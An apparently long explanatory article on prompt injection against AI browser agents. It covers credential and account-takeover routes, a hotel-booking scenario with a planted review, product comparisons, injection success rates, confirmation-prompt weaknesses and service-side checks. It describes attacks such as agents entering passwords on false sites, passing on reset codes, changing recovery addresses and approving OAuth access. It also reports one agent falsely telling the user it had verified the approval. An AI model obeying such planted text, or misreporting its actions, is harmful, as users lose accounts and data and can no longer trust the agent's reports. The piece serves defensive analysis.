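| An unlocked password manager | Possible | Demonstrated inside the vault: Comet and 1Password | Demonstrated with a tool that hands over saved logins: Vault Mirage | Demonstrated: Comet and 1Password | Possible, if the vault holds codes or the mailbox login | Demonstrated for the password: Comet and 1Password |
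| An open target account | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed, unless the account is the vault's own | Closed | Possible, if the site asks for no password |
| An open mailbox | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed at 1Password without the Secret Key | Demonstrated: Comet and Perplexity | Possible, through an emailed reset |
| A script-running tool, plus the state the route needs | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Demonstrated: Claude in Chrome and Slack | Demonstrated for the password: Claude in Chrome and X |

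An empty browser is the only state that closes every route, and only until someone enters a credential. The LoginTrap agents started in empty browsers and still gave away data supplied with the task. LoginTrap did not count passwords separately, so the GitHub demonstration by Mudryi and colleagues is firmer evidence of password theft in this case.

A few of the entries are judgement calls. Reading a filled password counts only as possible because, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw two agents read the characters behind the dots, the researchers made the request themselves and no attacker was involved. In Shapira and colleagues' Facebook case, the agent unmasked the field, so it may not have needed another way to read the password. Vault Mirage, the fake Amazon login, is in the row for an unlocked password manager because its agents could fetch any saved login on request.

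The last column covers two different changes. Researchers have demonstrated the password change, but apparently not the change of recovery address.

Real browsers are usually in several of these states at once, and the combinations are more dangerous than any single state. An agent that has only an open account can't make a sensitive change on a site that first asks for the current password. If a password manager will also fill in that password, the agent can go ahead, as Comet did at 1Password. When Comet stole the Perplexity code, it likewise used both an open mailbox and an open Perplexity account.

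### One hotel booking in three set-ups

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a hotel booking by one night. One of the guest reviews on the booking page contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them.

In the first set-up, the agent works in the user's everyday browser. The user is logged in to the travel site, Gmail and a dozen other services, saved passwords fill automatically, and the password manager is unlocked. The planted review could send the agent to a Facebook login form, to the vault's website or to Gmail for a reset code. The user gives up no convenience, because the agent can log in again if the travel site's session has expired, find the hotel's confirmation in the mailbox and correct the date in the calendar.

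In the second set-up, the user keeps the same browser but locks the password manager and requires approval for every fill, in a window that the agent can't click. The user also has to delete the browser's own saved passwords, or Firefox would still fill them in as pages load. If the review sends the agent to Facebook, the user sees a request for a Facebook password during a hotel task and has a good reason to refuse. Asking for the current password also works as a check again, because nothing supplies it without the user's approval.

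Gmail is still open, though, so the agent can pass on a code or use one to reset a password. The user can also no longer rely on the agent to work unattended. If they start the task before lunch and the travel site has logged them out, the agent will be waiting at the login page when they come back.

The third set-up is a separate browser profile, logged in only to the travel site, with no saved passwords or password manager. The agent can't reach the Facebook password, the vault or the mailbox. It can still cancel the booking, read the user's past trips and perhaps spend money on a stored card. If the travel site lets a logged-in user change the email address without entering a password, the attacker can have the agent change it to the attacker's own address, then take over the account later by requesting a password reset from another computer.

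The agent is also less useful in this profile. It can't read the confirmation email or update the calendar, and if the travel site emails a code, the user has to copy it from the other profile.

| Route | Everyday browser | Manager locked, filling on approval | Separate profile, one site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading or unmasking a filled password | Open | Closed until the user approves a fill | Closed |
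| Entering a password on a false site | Open | Closed, unless the agent reads a password after an approved fill | Closed |
| Opening the vault | Open | Closed, unless its website is already open | Closed |
| Passing on a code | Open | Open | Closed |
| Changing a password | Open | Open through an emailed reset | Closed if the travel site asks for the current password |
| Changing a recovery address | Open | Open on sites that ask for no password | Open on the travel site if it asks for no password |

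The separate profile closes the most routes, but only because the one site it is logged in to is a travel site. If it were logged in only to Gmail, an attacker could still use password-reset emails to take over the user's other accounts.

Trail of Bits traced attacks on several agentic browsers to inadequate isolation. Users can set up some isolation themselves with a separate browser profile, but this doesn't isolate the computer. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity's Michael Bargury showed a calendar invitation that used Comet to take over a PC in about five seconds, according to SC Media. Comet could read and write local files at the time, and a clean profile would not have removed that access. Perplexity has since fixed the flaw.

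### The Washington study and the products

The table of states does not show which tools a given agent has. The widest independent comparison is the University of Washington study by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, which found that four of seven agentic browsers met the conditions for cross-origin attacks. The researchers tested iframes, password fields and what each agent could read from other tabs. Copilot in Edge read several tabs from different sites without asking, while Brave's Leo, Gemini and Claude did so only when the user had included the tabs in the request. Copilot could therefore read a mailbox in a neighbouring tab, but it would not type into pages, so it could not have entered a code into an attacker's form.

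Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on earlier chats when they answered questions in a new tab. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how this memory could mislead a user without any injection. A user visits a phishing page that imitates their bank, the agent stores the false contact details, and weeks later it gives the user the false phone number as the bank's. The researchers saw agents mix memories but did not carry out this attack. If the attack works, a separate profile gives less protection than it appears to. Most of these products save chat history to the user's account with the AI company, so a false detail may carry over when someone uses the same account in both profiles.

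The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, and Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that "Browser agents aren't ready for the public". In their online guidance, the researchers give milder advice to proceed with caution, especially with Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts. They rank Brave, Edge and Firefox as safer but more limited. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, paid for part of the work. The funding matters little because anyone can check the results with the published test pages, but the results go out of date quickly. By August, Zenity had made Copilot in Edge open a malicious site that ran malware, SC Media reports.

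The table below draws on makers' own documents about which browser states their agents can use, except for the Comet entry and the mention of scripts, which come from researchers' accounts.

| Product | What the agent can use | How to take some of it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini in Chrome, auto browse | Accounts the user is logged in to, and saved logins with permission | Delete sites from the list of permitted automatic logins |
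| Claude in Chrome | Existing logins, and scripts in pages | Enterprise administrators can limit it to approved domains |
| Comet | Existing logins, and an unlocked manager's website | Block the agent on chosen sites |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode (withdrawn) | Existing logins, but not saved passwords or autofill | Logged-out mode |

Auto browse and Claude in Chrome both start in the rows for open accounts and, for most people, an open mailbox. Google seems to have limited the damage better than its competitors. According to SC Media, Zenity got Gemini to delete servers in a user's Amazon cloud account but struggled to make it open a malicious address, and Google was the only one of the five makers to patch everything Zenity reported.

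Atlas had the setting closest to the table's first row. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that in agent mode, the agent could not "access saved passwords, or use autofill data". In logged-out mode, it also started without the browser's existing cookies and logged in to an account only if the user approved. OpenAI also said the agent could not run code in the browser and would pause on sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching.

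These limits covered the stored passwords but not everything on the page. In the Washington tests, agent mode read a masked password field while in its logged-in state. In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, past their guardrails. Zenity also made Atlas publish a user's private code repositories on GitHub, which required only a logged-in GitHub account. In logged-out mode, the agent would have had no GitHub account to misuse unless the user had approved a login there.

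OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026 and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. It also warned users about exported cookie and session files. Anyone who has such a file may be able to use the accounts in it. Atlas's restriction may not have carried over to the replacement. Android Authority (2026) reported that the desktop app's browser would have a password manager and autofill. In its notice, OpenAI promises "account login support" but doesn't say whether the agent can use saved passwords.

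### Injection rates and repeated exposure

Everything so far assumes that an injection succeeds, which is much less likely with recent models than it was in 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic published browser injection success rates of 3.8% for Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards and at most 0.3% for its newest models with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to the Opus 5 system card, no attack worked in any of 129 browser scenarios.

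The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent samples of what attackers will try, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. They probably aren't, because Anthropic chose them and real attackers will look for something it left out.

Even a low success rate per page can add up to a high risk over many pages. Suppose each hostile page has a 1% chance of misleading the agent, and the agent meets 100 of them independently. The chance that it resists them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one misleads it is about 63%. The table repeats this calculation for other rates, including the 0.08% ceiling that Anthropic gives for Opus 4.8 against known techniques. These illustrative figures are not forecasts for any product.

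| Chance per hostile page | At least one success in 10 exposures | At least one success in 100 exposures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3.8% | 32% | 98% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts raised that to 33.6%, and a hundred raised it to 63%. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so further attempts on them achieved little. The formula therefore exaggerates what an attacker gains by trying repeatedly against the same obstacle. It fits better when a user meets many unrelated attacks.

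Repeating an attack still made it more likely to succeed against that generation of models. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a Gray Swan test of general prompt injection, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. That test was not specific to browsers, so its results don't belong in the table above.

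No one knows how many hostile pages a person will encounter. Somebody who uses an agent to compare prices may go months without meeting one. But users don't always control their exposure, because an attacker who knows an email address can send as many messages as the spam filter lets through. Attackers can also improve the text of their injections. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) distinguishes hand-written injections from those that a program repeatedly refines to make the agent more likely to comply. A success rate measured with one kind may not hold for the other.

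Better testing would also help. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a system in which Chrome's agent requests a site's genuine address and a proxy returns a synthetic copy. Researchers could use the same setup to serve a fake login page at a realistic fake address, which the LoginTrap experiment lacked, and see whether the agent notices.

### The earliest control in each case

The rate is how often an agent goes wrong, and other controls determine how far it gets when it does. For each case, the table names the control that would have stopped the attack earliest, where possible before the agent reached a credential.

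| Case | What the user wanted | Earliest control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do Browser and Facebook | An ordinary task on a travel site | Keep the agent on that site |
| Browser Use and GitHub | A reading of the posted issues | A domain list without the attacker's site |
| LoginTrap | A search or comparison | A check on whether the task needs a login |
| Vault Mirage | A reply to an email and a visit to its link | Origin matching in the tool that supplies passwords |
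| Comet and 1Password | Help with a meeting | A block on the agent at 1Password's site |
| Comet and Perplexity | A summary of a Reddit page | A summary tool that can't leave the page |
| Claude in Chrome with Slack, X and Claude.ai | A summary of recent emails | A summary tool that can't run scripts or open sites |

These entries are inferences from the published steps, since nobody has rerun the attacks with the controls in place. Only two of the seven attacks, Vault Mirage and the 1Password theft, depend on a control at the password itself. In most of the others, the user had asked for something to read, and the agent could do far more than reading requires. A read-only summary tool would have stopped both mailbox thefts at the first step.

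It would not have helped with the hotel booking. The agent has to act on the travel site to move a booking, so a control must distinguish the change the user wants from one they don't. That is much harder, and vendors often leave it to the user through a confirmation prompt.

### Where confirmation prompts fail

Confirmation prompts stop some attacks. Many of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's crude injections failed because the agent asked for confirmation before it acted. But the people reading those prompts were security researchers who expected attacks. Somebody who has approved nine genuine logins in a week will probably approve the tenth without reading the prompt.

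The wording of an approval prompt may mislead even a careful reader. An agent that works from the DOM learns what a button does partly from labels in the page's code. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that an attacker can change what the agent takes a button to be without changing what a person sees. Suppose a button saves the attacker's address as a new recovery address, but its hidden label says it saves travel preferences. If the prompt repeats the agent's understanding, it will ask the user to approve a change of travel preferences, and approving it will add the attacker's address to the account.

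An approval prompt also tends to appear in the middle of a task that the user recognises. A request to open Gmail looks reasonable when the user expects a hotel confirmation email. Zenity's Stav Cohen uses the term "intent collision" for when an agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan, according to The Hacker News (2026). PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that approval prompts did not reliably stop every chain of actions in Zenity's research, though it adds that the research did not confirm widespread attacks on real users.

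Anthropic's classifier should reduce this fatigue, because users then get fewer prompts from Claude. But unlike Google's critic, the classifier receives page content, including the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's safety guide. Text in the screenshot might therefore influence the classifier as well as the agent, although Anthropic's test results suggest that this is hard to do.

An agent can press the approve button on websites' own confirmation screens. *The Agent Clicks Approve* tested this with an OAuth-style consent screen, where an account holder gives another company's app access to their account. The user asked an agent to summarize a page. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access request as a routine step holding up the work. The agent followed the link and approved the request. In a second scenario, the note supplied a web address where the service would send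 the account's future billing events.

The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in Browser Use, and they carried out the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When a harmless note replaced the attack, they did so in none of 92 runs. In one attack run, GPT-5.5 told the user that it had checked and approved the access and that the work could now proceed, so the attack would have looked like good news to the user. The first table has no column for this kind of access, because the attacker needs only an account that is already open, without a password or code, and doesn't change the recovery address.

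The researcher gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a written rule that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. With the same rule, only 1 of 10 succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the parties and used the usual technical terms. Testing only that version would have suggested that the rule nearly solved the problem.

A check at the service stopped the attacks. Before the agent started, the test system recorded which app and account, or which web address, the user's task had named. The service then rejected any request that didn't match. The agents were misled as often as before and sent the request in all 70 attack runs, but the service refused every one. It accepted the action in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it. When the user named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong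 account in 5 of 5 runs, and the service rejected each request. GPT-5.5 never approved the wrong account.

The test site had no login or separate confirmation step, so a real service might have stopped some of these attacks by other means. The test system also received the user's request in advance, whereas a real service would need a trustworthy way to learn it. With that information, a service could apply the same comparison to recovery addresses and accept a new one only if the user had named it in the task. The request to move a hotel booking names no email address, so the travel site would refuse to change the recovery address even if the agent had followed the planted review's instructions.
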